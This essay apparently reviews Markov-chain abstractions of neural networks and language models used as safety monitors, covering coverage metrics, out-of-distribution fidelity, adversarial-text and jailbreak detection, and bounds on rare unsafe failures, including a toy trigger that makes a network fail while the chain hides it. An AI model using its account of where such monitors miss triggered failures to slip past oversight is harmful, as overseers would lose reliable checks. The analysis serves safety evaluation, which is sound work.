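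### How the abstraction map can hide novelty

In a grid, a new vector can land in a cell that was empty in training. K-means assigns every new vector to the nearest existing centre, however far away, so state coverage is 100% by construction. New transitions between clusters can still appear, but they are rare when there are few clusters.

Song and colleagues deal with this by adding a distance limit. They count a vector as unseen if it is further from its centre than the largest such distance in the training data. But the same limit applies to every cluster. Suppose there are two clusters, and the farthest training vector is 1 unit from the centre in the first and 4 units in the second. The limit is then 4, so a new vector 3 units from the first centre counts as known, though it is three times as far out as any training vector in that cluster. A single outlier in the training data can also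 raise the limit for every cluster.

A separate limit for each cluster would work better. The analyst could set each limit at the distance that contains 99% of the cluster's vectors on a second sample of ordinary inputs. About 1% of ordinary vectors would then count as new, and a much higher share on another set of inputs would show that those inputs produce vectors unlike the ordinary ones.

Song and colleagues compared 180 settings on ten tasks, using three small models from 2023 (Alpaca-7b, Llama2-7b and CodeLlama-13b). Keeping more principal components improved coverage on eight of the ten tasks. Clustering usually gave better coverage and succinctness than grids. Succinctness is the number of abstract states divided by the number of hidden-state vectors. (Lower raw scores are better, but their charts show ranks, where higher is better.) They note that an abstraction with one state has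 the best possible succinctness but the least information.

Some of Song and colleagues' grids divide ten components into ten intervals each, which gives 10¹⁰ cells, or into 15 intervals each, which gives about 5.8 × 10¹¹. A million hidden-state vectors could occupy at most one cell in 10,000 of the smaller grid. Song and colleagues attribute the grids' poor coverage to these empty cells, but that does not fit their written definition. It counts a grid state as unseen only if it lies outside the grid, so a vector in an empty interior cell counts as seen. If the denominator includes the empty cells, they reduce the unseen share, which would favour grids. The code may use a different rule.

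These results are weak evidence that clusters represent a language model better than grids do, because the distance rule for clusters is lenient and the ranks don't measure how large the differences were. The settings with better coverage were also not consistently better at detecting abnormal outputs. Adding components made small changes to a hidden-state vector more likely to move it to a different abstract state. A transition can therefore look new simply because a vector has crossed a nearby boundary.

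### Estimating the unseen share without held-out data

Held-out runs give a direct estimate of how often new transitions occur. The Good-Turing estimator gives one from the original data alone. Good published it in 1953, and *Just Wing It* (2024), which studies the problem for Markov chains, notes that the idea is also attributed to Turing. The formula is

estimated probability that the next transition is new = N₁ / N

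where N is the number of observed transitions and N₁ is the number of transition types that occurred exactly once.

This works because, if we delete one observation at random, the chance that its type no longer occurs in the data is N₁/N, the fraction of observations whose type occurred only once. Removing one observation from a large dataset hardly changes it, so N₁/N is also roughly the chance that the next observation will have a new type.

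If 40 types occurred once among 10,000 observed transitions, the estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. That sounds negligible, but a long run has many chances to include something new. If new transitions fell independently, the share of 200-step traces with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

An abstraction can therefore cover 99.6% of steps and fail to cover most whole traces.

But the steps of a trace are not independent, and *Just Wing It* warns that Good-Turing is known to work for Markov data only under restrictive conditions. New transitions may come in bursts, for example when one unusual prompt takes the network through a series of unfamiliar states. A run may also get stuck in an unfamiliar loop and repeat the same new transition 30 times, and Good-Turing ignores that transition because it did not occur exactly once.

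If the traces themselves are independent, the analyst can avoid both problems by leaving out whole traces instead of single steps. The fraction of traces containing a transition that occurs in no other trace estimates the chance that a new trace will contain an unseen transition. In the example, the 10,000 transitions make 50 traces of 200 steps. Suppose the 40 transitions that occur once are the only ones confined to a single trace. The estimate is 2/50, or 4%, if they all fall in two traces, and 40/50, or 80%, if they fall in 40 different traces. The step-level estimate is 0.4% in both cases.

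Neither version is reliable when the unseen behaviour consists of a single rare event. If 100 runs of the trigger example miss T, every transition in the data occurs 100 times, so both estimates are zero, although one new run in 100 will go through T. Good-Turing estimates the probability of unseen transitions from the rarely seen ones, so it works best when there are many different rare transitions and the data includes some of them.

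### Full coverage by a wrong model

A one-state abstraction covers every state, transition and path, and it assigns its own traces a likelihood of 1. Coverage therefore has to be read alongside a score that penalises merging states, such as next-token agreement or likelihood on a common set of events.

The problem also occurs in less extreme cases, such as the trigger example. The 10,000 runs used to build the chain contain all its states and all six transitions. New runs of the same network can't add any, so coverage is 100% by any of the definitions above (or 0% in the convention of Song and colleagues), even though the chain has lost the dependence on T.

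Counting short paths does not help if the analyst only looks for new ones. The network produces five different three-state paths: S→N→M, S→T→M, N→M→E, T→M→E, and T→M→U. All five occur in the original data, so path coverage is also 100%.

The reverse comparison does find the error. The chain predicts that the path N, M, U will occur about 50 times in the 10,000 runs, but the network never takes it. If the chain were right, the probability of never seeing this path would be below one in 10²¹. An analyst can run this check on any abstraction by listing the paths that the chain predicts often enough that they should appear in the data, then looking for any that are missing.

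If M lasted for several steps, only a path long enough to include both the trigger and the ending would reveal the error. But the number of possible paths grows quickly with their length. Even the coarsest of the three speech abstractions in the table above, with 595 states, has 354,025 possible transitions and about 211 million possible three-state paths. Most of these paths will be missing from any dataset for reasons that don't indicate an error.

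### Whether coverage predicts faults

Testers use coverage in the hope that inputs which reach new parts of a network will also reveal new faults. *DeepStellar* tests this on two recurrent networks that classify handwritten digits. Starting from 100 correctly classified images, a program made small changes that should not alter the digit, such as slight rotations, and collected the images that the network then got wrong. It reused correctly classified variants as starting points if they increased coverage. Du and colleagues compared this with random changes and with DeepTest, an existing tool guided by neuron coverage. Each method ran for six hours, and the figures are averages over five repetitions:

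| Method | State coverage, LSTM | Transition coverage, LSTM | Errors found, LSTM | Errors found, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by state coverage | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 | 69,777 |
| Guided by transition coverage | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 | 35,228 |
| Random changes | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 | 19,738 |
| DeepTest | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 | 244 |

Both kinds of guidance found more errors than random changes, but higher coverage did not always go with more errors. State-coverage guidance found about twice as many errors as transition-coverage guidance, even though its transition coverage was much lower. Random changes also reached more transitions than state-coverage guidance but found far fewer errors. The table counts distinct images, so thousands of them may expose the same weakness.

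The speech experiment gives a further reason for caution, because much of the increase in coverage evidently came from adding varied inputs, whether or not they caused serious errors. On the coarsest grid, adding 1,100 adversarial clips to the 100 ordinary ones raised state coverage from 67.9% to 74.1%, while adding 1,100 clips with mild changes, such as a different speed or volume, raised it to 74.5%. The adversarial clips raised basic transition coverage more, to 44.0% against 37.9%. But on the finest grid, the mild changes added more transitions by weight, 9.1% against 6.2%.

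Researchers have argued over the same issue for neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017. In its simplest form, this is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute. Critics found that some coverage criteria correlate poorly with model quality. Defenders accept that the criteria have limits but point to benefits in testing, and some have proposed better criteria. One newer criterion, NLC, sums the covariances between neurons in the same layer, so it reflects how neurons vary together as well as whether each one activates.

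For language models, the evidence in favour includes *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024). It reports significant differences in neuron coverage between ordinary queries and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It proposes using these differences to detect jailbreaks in real time and to decide which test cases to run first.

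However, jailbreaks are often strange text, which may activate unusual neurons whether or not it breaks the model's safeguards. Ren and colleagues address this kind of problem by comparing inputs that cause errors with inputs that merely contain noise, using seven criteria on five transformer models and four tasks. The erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that erroneous inputs increase coverage mostly because they are new.

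Ren and colleagues found more support for coverage as a measure of variety. It behaved as expected in 26 of 33 configurations when the inputs became more diverse in distribution, and in 30 of 33 when they came from more categories. Using coverage to guide test generation helped only slightly, increasing adversarial examples by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. Some criteria also depend on the order of the inputs, which adds randomness to the score. Ren and colleagues still recommend coverage as a complement to other tests, preferably with several criteria together.

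These studies measure neurons, not abstract states, so their results may not carry over fully to Markov abstractions. But the comparison with noise is easy to repeat with abstract states. An analyst who finds that unsafe runs visit many new states should also measure how many new states appear in harmless runs on equally unusual prompts. If the two rates are similar, the new states are a sign of unfamiliar text and provide little evidence about safety.

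## Scoring an abstraction on out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the data used to build the abstraction. An adversarial input is one altered to make the network fail. Papers about such inputs often treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether the abstraction still matches the network on these inputs. The second is whether the abstraction gives their traces a low probability, so that an analyst can use it to detect them.

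A Markov chain can reliably flag unusual inputs and still poorly predict the model's behavior on them. In the trigger example, suppose an analyst scores each run by the average of the chain's transition probabilities along its trace. An ordinary run S, N, M, E scores 0.995. A run with the trigger scores 0.668 if it ends safely and 0.338 if it doesn't, so a threshold of 0.8 separates triggered runs from ordinary ones without error. Yet the chain's probability of failure after the trigger is 0.005, while the true probability is 0.5. The alarm works because the step from S to T is rare, and it would work equally well if everything the chain predicted after T were wrong.

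The likelihood of new runs can also fail to reveal that the inputs have changed. If the new inputs come from a topic where the trigger never occurs, every run follows S, N, M, E. The chain already assigns this path a probability of 98.5%, so it describes these runs almost perfectly.

### Measuring fidelity under a shift

To test an abstraction on out-of-distribution inputs, an analyst can hold out a whole group of inputs instead of a random sample, grouping them by length, style, topic or source. The analyst builds the abstraction on the other groups, freezes the abstraction map and the transition table, and runs the network on the group left out. They then recompute label agreement, one-step distance, likelihood and coverage, and compare each score with its value on an ordinary held-out sample. Repeating this for every group gives a gap for each. The worst group is worth reporting separately,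 because an average can hide a group on which the abstraction fails completely.

The worst group will score low partly by chance. If the true agreement is 95% in each of ten groups of 100 inputs, the lowest score will average about 91.4%. Scoring the worst group again on fresh inputs removes this bias.

In the trigger example, suppose the new source contains the trigger in 10% of runs instead of 1%. The network itself has not changed, and the chain is the one fitted to the old runs:

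| Score | Trigger in 1% of runs | Trigger in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Network's rate of unsafe endings | 0.5% | 5% |
| Chain's rate of unsafe endings | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Label agreement | 99.5% | 95% |
| Recall on U | 0% | 0% |
| Average one-step TV | 0.0033 | 0.048 |
| KL divergence per trace, in nats | 0.0245 | 0.345 |
| State and transition coverage | 100% | 100% |

The chain now underestimates the failure rate by a factor of ten, but its label agreement is still 95%, which many papers would report as a success. Coverage does not change. The one-step distance and the KL divergence each rise about fourteenfold, so they show the problem much more clearly.

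About 0.14 of the 0.345 nats come from S, where the chain assigns a probability of 0.01 to a trigger. That probability describes the old inputs rather than the network, so even a perfect model of the network's dynamics would include it. The other 0.20 nats come from M, where the chain merges two histories that the network processes differently.

An analyst can separate the two causes by re-estimating the transition table on the new inputs while keeping the map frozen. In this example, refitting changes the probability of moving from M to U to 0.05 and corrects the chain's overall failure rate. The KL divergence falls only to 0.13 nats, all of it at M. Any divergence that remains after refitting on plentiful data comes from the map, so more data of the same kind won't remove it.

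### Simplified models that match only on familiar data

The most direct evidence that this happens in trained networks comes from Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified one part of a transformer, left the rest running, and checked whether the simplified version still made the same predictions as the original. They did not build Markov chains, but they used k-means and singular value decomposition (SVD), a relative of principal component analysis, and most abstraction maps rely on tools of this kind.

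Friedman and colleagues simplified attention. At each position, a transformer computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector for each earlier position, and the best matches determine which earlier tokens the model uses. The researchers recorded keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences, then either projected new ones onto the few most important directions from SVD or replaced each new one with its nearest cluster centre.

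Their first models were two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket still open. On test strings whose patterns of opening and closing had occurred in training, the SVD version matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions, even when reduced to four dimensions. On strings with new patterns, the original remained almost perfect but the SVD version deviated considerably, so an analyst who relied on it would have concluded that the model could not generalise.

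The familiar test strings were also much shorter than the training strings, with at most 30 symbols, so length could have explained part of the gap. Friedman and colleagues therefore divided the strings with new patterns into those of up to 32 symbols and longer ones.

A simplified model can also overstate the original's accuracy. A third simplification, which made the model attend only to its single best match, agreed with the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting. There, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. An abstraction with the same bias would hide real failures, which for safety work is worse than underestimating the network. It would also have passed a test on new patterns, so a good result under one kind of shift does not guarantee a good result under another.

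Friedman and colleagues traced some of the errors to the information the simplification keeps. In the bracket models, a prominent direction in the key and query vectors encoded whether the nesting depth was odd or even. When the models made mistakes at familiar depths, they tended to attend to a bracket two levels too high or too low. At depths of 11 and 12, an eight-dimensional simplification failed on cases that the original model handled. SVD discards the directions with the least variance first, and these evidently include finer information that the original needed at those depths. Fitting the simplification on more varied data might reduce the gap, but a feature can account for little of the variance even when the data includes it.

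The pattern partly held for four-layer models that predicted the next character of computer code. Models trained on Java agreed with their simplified versions more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement was not visibly lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because brackets in human-written code come with other clues. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head that seemed to copy these names cut agreement on them to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

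These experiments are a milder test than replacing the whole network with a table of transitions, because they left the rest of the network intact. Friedman and colleagues leave large language models to future work, so the size of the gap in a frontier model is an open question.

### Detecting adversarial texts

Dong and colleagues used their automata as alarms. Their score is not the likelihood of the trace. They take the label y that the network gave to text x, let the automaton compute the probability of reaching each label from the end of the trace, and form the ratio

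T(x) = P(x, y) / P(x, any other label)

A low ratio marks the text as adversarial. This assumes that an attacker usually changes a text just enough to push it across the network's decision boundary, so the automaton should assign the two labels about equal probability. For the nine-word film review, the ratio is 0.8463 / 0.1537, or about 5.5.

They tested this on 1,000 ordinary film reviews and 1,000 adversarial versions, which they made with an attack program called TextBugger. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for automata with different numbers of clusters:

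| Network | 2 clusters | 4 clusters | 6 clusters | 8 clusters | 10 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTMR, LSTM | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| RTMR, GRU | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| IMDB, GRU | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Dong and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.85 for RTMR and 0.93 for IMDB, but these figures match the best column for each dataset. The averages over all five columns are 0.79 for RTMR and 0.87 for IMDB.

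One likely reason AUC did not track fidelity in these experiments is that fidelity depends only on which label is more probable, while the alarm depends on how much more probable it is. With two clusters, the GRU automata have five states: a start, one state per cluster and one per label. Every trace therefore ends in one of two states, and the ratio can take at most four values, two for each label the network might give. Four values are enough to pick the right label most of the time but too few to rank 2,000 texts.

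Some infidelity to the network can also make the ratio better at detecting adversarial inputs. If the automaton prefers a different label from the network, the ratio falls below 1 and the input is likely to be flagged. An automaton that matched the network on ordinary reviews but not on adversarial ones would be an excellent detector because it would disagree with the network where the network is wrong.

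There are other reasons to interpret these values cautiously. The network's own output probabilities give the same kind of ratio without extra computation, and Dong and colleagues do not report how well that ratio detects adversarial text. An attacker who knew about the alarm could keep changing the text until it was well past the boundary. When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even with an AUC of 0.93. If the scores of both kinds of text followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary texts would catch about 67% of adversarial ones. If one text in 1,000 were adversarial, only about one alarm in 75 would be correct.

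### Detecting restyled text with language models

Song and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *LUNA*. For out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, they score a text by the average transition probability along its abstract trace. In one example, an ordinary sentence scores 0.78 and a sentence rewritten in the style of Shakespeare scores 0.34.

This average is less sensitive to a single unlikely transition than a likelihood would be. If a trace has 50 transitions with probability 0.8 and one of them drops to zero, the average falls only to 0.784, while the likelihood of the whole trace becomes zero. The average therefore suits inputs that look slightly odd throughout, such as restyled text, better than a long, ordinary prompt with one trigger phrase.

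The out-of-distribution data consisted of 873 ordinary sentences from a sentiment dataset and 8,730 restyled ones. The adversarial data consisted of 11,484 items from the AdvGLUE++ benchmark. The third task was to detect hallucinations, meaning false answers or incorrect code. Song and colleagues gave each abstract state a value equal to the average truthfulness of the training answers that passed through it, then scored each answer by the average value of the states along its trace.

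Of their 180 settings, they reported AUC only for those where transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal inputs:

| Task | Language model | Significant settings | Mean AUC | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restyled sentences | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Restyled sentences | Llama2-7b | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial texts | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
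| Adversarial texts | Llama2-7b | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Alpaca-7b | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Llama2-7b | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Incorrect code (HumanEval) | CodeLlama-13b | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Song and colleagues conclude that detection is effective because these means are above 0.5, the value expected from random guessing. But the means leave out about half the settings for the first four rows, and more than half for TruthfulQA. If the omitted settings for restyled sentences were close to 0.5, the means over all settings would be about 0.53 for Alpaca and 0.57 for Llama 2. With so much data, even weak detection can also be statistically significant. If the test used all 9,603 sentences, an AUC of 0.52 would be enough for significance.

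The best values, by contrast, overstate what the same settings would achieve on new data, because each is the highest of up to 180 results. For restyled sentences, the best setting on both Llama 2 and Alpaca used a Markov chain with 200 clusters, but the AUC on Alpaca was only 0.65. The choice of language model seems to matter at least as much as the choice of abstraction.

Song and colleagues restyled sentences because the training data of large language models is either unavailable or too big to search. Llama 2 has very probably read Shakespeare, so the restyled sentences are new to the abstraction but not to the model. They are still a fair test of an alarm for inputs outside the abstraction's own data. The experiment does not test whether the chain still predicts the model's next state on such sentences, and the three models are far smaller and older than today's frontier models.

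### Metrics that contain the answer

Trying 180 settings on labelled failures takes a lot of work, so a fidelity metric that predicted which abstraction would make a good alarm would be useful. Song and colleagues computed 12 metrics for each setting and correlated them with AUC. "Semantics preciseness" had by far the strongest correlations, from 0.81 to 1.00 across the ten combinations of task and model. They take this as a sign that an abstraction needs precise semantics to perform well.

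The definition explains most of this result. The paper uses "semantics" for the value attached to a state or transition, which for hallucinations is the truthfulness value. Preciseness compares the value that the abstraction assigns with the true value of the answer. The alarm averages the same assigned values, and AUC measures how well that average separates true answers from false ones. Both metrics therefore measure how well one set of values fits one set of labels, much as accuracy and AUC do for a single classifier. On two tasks the correlation is 1.00 by both methods, one of which uses only rank order, so preciseness and AUC must have ranked the settings identically, or almost so.

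Song and colleagues cannot have computed exactly this formula. It gives the mean of the true value minus the assigned value, which is an error, yet they treat higher values as better. Positive and negative errors would also cancel. Each state's value is the average over its training data, so the mean error on that data is exactly zero for every abstraction. The code presumably uses a different version.

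"Perplexity" has a similar problem. *LUNA* reports the difference in perplexity between normal and abnormal data, so this metric too measures how well the chain separates them, not how well it predicts the network's traces. Its correlation with AUC reaches 0.90 for Llama 2 on both restyled and adversarial texts, but the correlation is −0.08 for false answers on Alpaca, where the alarm uses truthfulness values instead of transition probabilities.

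The metrics that don't use labelled failures do much worse. Across tasks, the correlation with AUC ranges from −0.33 to 0.42 for coverage, from −0.38 to 0.48 for succinctness, and from −0.44 to 0.56 for the randomness of the chain's transitions. At least one entry in the published tables is wrong, since it gives a rank correlation of −1.23, which is below the minimum possible value of −1.

Song and colleagues recommend choosing a setting by combining several metrics, including preciseness and perplexity, and report that this picked the setting with the highest AUC on all four coding tasks. This is unsurprising, because preciseness is nearly the same thing as AUC. An analyst with enough labelled failures to compute preciseness could compute AUC directly. Without those labels, the analyst can use only the metrics that don't predict AUC.

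### Small perturbations

Trivial changes in the hidden state should not change the abstract state. Song and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of test vectors that a change smaller than ε could move into a different abstract state. Lower sensitivity is better under this definition, and an abstraction with only one state gets a perfect score of zero.

On a grid, sensitivity follows almost entirely from the number of dimensions. A vector can change cell if it lies within ε of a wall in any direction. If vectors spread evenly over cells of width w in d dimensions, the share that can is

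1 − (1 − 2ε/w)ᵈ

When ε is 1% of the cell width, the share of a cubic cell's volume within ε of its boundary is 6% in three dimensions and 18% in ten. This calculation doesn't use the network, which may be why the correlation between sensitivity and AUC never exceeded 0.20.

A more informative test is to perturb the input, for example by substituting a synonym, and record whether the network's output changes and whether the abstract trace changes. If only the trace changes, the abstraction is making a distinction that does not affect the network's output at that point. If only the output changes, the abstraction has missed a change in behaviour, and an alarm based on the trace alone would not detect an adversarial text that caused this error.

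Du, Li and colleagues, who also wrote *DeepStellar*, build an abstraction around this kind of test in *Marble* (2020). They define the robustness of a recurrent network at a word as the probability that its output stays the same when a random substitute replaces the word. In their example, the word "that" in "I really like that movie" can become "the", "that" or "this" with equal probability. Only "the" changes the output, so the robustness is 2/3.

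Measuring the distribution of outputs under substitution directly takes many runs of the network for every word. Du and colleagues do this once, on the training data, and store the average distribution for each pair of abstract state and input word in a Markov decision process, a Markov chain whose transition probabilities also depend on the input. For a new sentence, the analyst looks up the stored value.

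The average is only useful if the hidden vectors in a state behave alike, so Du and colleagues start with a single state and split any state whose vectors differ too much. Suppose a state contains three vectors, whose probabilities of output 1 under substitution are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The average is 5/9, and the mean squared error, summed over both outputs, is 4/81 (about 0.049). If that exceeds a chosen threshold, say 1/27 (about 0.037), the algorithm groups the vectors by their robustness. It then trains a classifier to separate the groups by position and makes each side of the boundary a new state. In the example, both new states have zero error. The splitting continues until every state's error is below the threshold.

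Ordinary k-means groups vectors that are close together, even if they behave differently. *Marble* groups them by behaviour first, which is the right approach for the merged state M. But its stopping rule uses an average, which hides rare histories. If an analyst applied the same rule to the endings after M, the mean squared error would be only 0.005, because 99% of the visits come through N. That is well below 1/27, so the algorithm would not split M. With the trigger in 10% of runs, the error would be 0.045 and the algorithm would split M. A threshold on the largest error, which is 0.49 even in the original data, would split M in both cases.

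Du and colleagues tested *Marble* on six networks that classified news titles, toxic comments and the sentiment of texts. *Marble* took 0.03 seconds per input, compared with 52.8 minutes for POPQORN, an earlier method for recurrent networks. Part of POPQORN's extra time goes to computing guaranteed bounds, which *Marble* does not provide. POPQORN also assumes continuous inputs, which makes it imprecise for words. Du and colleagues then attacked the inputs that each method rated least and most robust. Compared with POPQORN's selections, attacks succeeded more often on the inputs *Marble* rated least robust and less often on those it rated most robust.

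These comparisons do not show how *Marble* performs under a distribution shift. Du and colleagues intend it for new inputs that resemble the training data, and its stored values come from substitutions in training sentences. For text from another source, the hold-out test by group can also check the robustness estimates. An analyst can measure robustness by substitution on a sample from each group and compare the results with the stored values.

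## What an average score implies about rare unsafe trajectories

Most fidelity scores are averages over runs, but an unsafe trajectory may occur in only one run in a thousand or a million. A good average score limits the absolute difference between the network's and the chain's probabilities of such a trajectory, but puts a much weaker limit on their ratio. The ratio matters more when both probabilities are small.

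### What a small distance guarantees

Let P(A) be the network's probability of an event A and Q(A) the chain's, where A is anything an analyst can read from the abstract trace, such as reaching U within 500 steps. Then

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

The first inequality follows from the definition of total variation distance, and the second is Pinsker's. In the trigger example, the distance between the trace distributions is 0.0099, so the probabilities the two models assign to any event differ by at most about one percentage point. An analyst who knew only the KL divergence of 0.0245 nats could still conclude that the difference is at most about 11 points.

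This is a strong guarantee because one number covers every event, including failures that nobody has thought of yet. If the chain gives some failure a probability of 0.1%, the network can't produce it in more than about 1.1% of runs. If the chain puts one kind of failure at 20% and another at 2%, the first must also be more common in the network. The same limit applies to averages: if each run has a penalty between 0 and 1, the expected penalties differ by at most 0.0099. A chain this close to its network therefore gives dependable estimates for failures that affect several per cent of runs.

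The guarantee requires the distance between whole traces, which can be much larger than the average distance per step. It also applies only to the input distribution on which the analyst measured the distance.

An error of one percentage point matters more when a model runs very often. Over a million runs, a distance of 0.0099 allows up to 9,900 more failures than the chain predicts. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that severe failures of language models can be rare and still matter at the scale of deployment.

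### The highest failure rate that a KL divergence allows

For rare events, the KL divergence gives a tighter limit than Pinsker's inequality suggests. Divide all traces into an unsafe group and a safe group, and let p be the network's probability of the unsafe group and q the chain's. The unsafe traces contribute p ln(p/q) to the KL divergence, plus p times the divergence between the two models' distributions within the group. This second term is never negative, and the same holds for the safe traces. Dropping the within-group terms gives

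p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(P‖Q)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that merging outcomes can't increase a divergence. The largest p that satisfies it is the highest true failure rate compatible with the chain's estimate q:

| KL per trace, in nats | Chain predicts 1 in 1,000 | Chain predicts 1 in a million | Chain predicts 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
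| 0.1 | 3.7% (37 times) | 1.2% (12,000 times) | 0.68% (6.8 million times) |
| 0.0245 | 1.4% (14 times) | 0.34% (3,400 times) | 0.18% (1.8 million times) |
| 0.001 | 0.27% (2.7 times) | 0.023% (230 times) | 0.0096% (96,000 times) |
| 0.00001 | 0.11% (1.1 times) | 0.00082% (8.2 times) | 0.00016% (1,600 times) |

With the divergence in the trigger example, a chain can assign a failure a probability of one in a million when the true rate is 0.34%. Over a million runs, that is about 3,400 failures instead of one.

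These limits cannot be lowered using the same two numbers alone, because some distribution reaches each limit. Multiplying the chain's probability of every unsafe trace by p/q and of every safe trace by (1 − p)/(1 − q) produces such a distribution. The within-group terms are then zero, so the inequality becomes an equality.

An extremely low failure estimate from a chain is hardly more reassuring than a moderately low one. In the table, when the chain's estimate q falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the highest compatible rate p falls by only 0.16 percentage points, from 0.34% to 0.18%. For small q, p is roughly KL / (ln(p/q) − 1), and the logarithm changes slowly.

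The highest possible unsafe rate also depends on the direction of the divergence. If a paper reports 0.0245 nats from the chain to the network, and the chain's estimate is one in a million, the network's actual rate could be as high as 2.4%, about seven times the rate in the table.

Long texts weaken the limit further because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token text has a divergence of 0.5 nats, which raises the network's highest compatible failure rate to 5.1%. Simple abstractions of language models are much further from their networks than that. The back-off n-gram rule that Nguyen tested on TinyStories had an average one-step distance of 0.466, which by Pinsker's inequality implies an average of at least 0.43 nats per token. At that rate, the total passes 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, after 32 tokens. The divergence then no longer rules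 out a network that always fails, even if the chain's failure probability is one in a million.

### What label agreement leaves open

A similar calculation works for classifiers. Suppose the abstraction and the network agree on a share 1 − d of inputs, and the network gives the unsafe label to a share u. Every unsafe input that the abstraction misses is a disagreement, so the missed inputs are at most a share d of all inputs. The abstraction's recall on the unsafe label is therefore at least 1 − d/u if u is larger than d, and can be zero otherwise.

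With 99% agreement, the abstraction's recall on unsafe inputs is at least 90% if the network labels 10% of inputs unsafe, and at least 50% if it labels 2% unsafe. If the network labels 1% or fewer unsafe, the abstraction may miss all of them. *DeepSeer* achieved 99.88% agreement on toxic comments, but an abstraction with that score could still miss an entire class that makes up 1,200 of every million inputs. Even perfect agreement on 10,000 test inputs only shows, at 95% confidence, that the abstraction and the network disagree on fewer than about 300 inputs in a million.

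Dong and colleagues present the loss of rare cases as a natural part of simplification. They say their use of probabilities was inspired by the way people understand complex systems, by "cutting corners (i.e., low-probabilistic cases)". Their automata keep many rare transitions, but their stopping rule depends only on label agreement. With a target of 99%, the rule would accept the fitted chain in the trigger example, which has 99.5% agreement, even though that chain doesn't separate the two kinds of M.

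That is reasonable when the purpose is explanation, because a small diagram of the common cases helps someone understand how a network usually classifies film reviews. But a safety analyst is often looking for the cases the diagram leaves out.

### Overall and conditional failure rates

The fitted chain in the trigger example gets the overall failure rate exactly right. Any chain fitted by counting complete runs reproduces the failure frequency in its data, whatever process generated them, so this match doesn't count in the chain's favour.

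To see why, count the visits to each state in the data. Apart from the start, where every run begins, the number of visits to a state equals the number of transitions into it. Dividing these counts by the number of runs gives the same equations that determine the chain's expected visits per run. The equations have only one solution, so the chain's expected number of visits to U must be 50/10,000, the observed frequency. (A run can enter U only once, so this is also the probability of reaching it.)

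A matching overall rate is therefore no evidence of fidelity. An analyst who wanted only that rate could count the failures and skip the chain. The reason for building a chain is usually to answer more detailed questions, and its answers to those can be badly wrong:

| Event | Network | Chain | Absolute difference | Network's rate divided by chain's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe ending | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
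| Unsafe ending, given N | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Unsafe ending, given T | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 100 |
| Run passes through T and ends unsafely | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.00495 | 100 |

In the first row, the failures that the chain adds after N exactly offset those it misses after T.

The last two rows describe the same mistake. The error is half a percentage point as a share of all runs, which the total variation guarantee allows, but almost 50 points as a share of the runs with a trigger. If both models give a condition the same probability t, their probabilities of an event given that condition can differ by up to TV/t. For the trigger, this limit is 0.0099/0.01, or 0.99, which rules out almost nothing. To guarantee an error of at most five points after the trigger, the distance would have to be at most 0.0005 for a trigger that occurs in 1% of runs, and at most 0.000005 for one that occurs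 once in 10,000 runs.

If the trigger appears in prompts by chance, the overall failure rate gives the expected number of failures. If someone can type the trigger on purpose, the relevant rate is the failure rate given T, which the chain understates by a factor of 100.

### Guarantees for chains learned from data

The result about overall rates does lead to a useful guarantee. Since the chain's failure rate equals the observed one, it is as reliable as any frequency estimated from independent runs. To bring it within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

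n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. With δ = 5%, this is about 18,400 runs for ε = 0.01 and 184 million for ε = 0.0001. A sharper bound that takes the observed rate into account needs only about 49,000 runs for ε = 0.0001 if none of them fails. This guarantee doesn't require the network to behave like a Markov chain, but it covers only the overall rate of one failure, and ε is an absolute error.

A broader guarantee covers every property expressible in computation tree logic (CTL), such as whether a run ever reaches a given set of states, always stays within one, or reaches one set while passing only through another. With enough data, the learned chain's probability of every such property is within ε of the true one, again with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee requires the analyst to know which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities, and to smooth the counts over those transitions.

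No learning method can offer the same guarantee for linear temporal logic, which describes more elaborate patterns over a run. However much data the analyst collects, any remaining error in a single transition makes the chain badly wrong about some such property.

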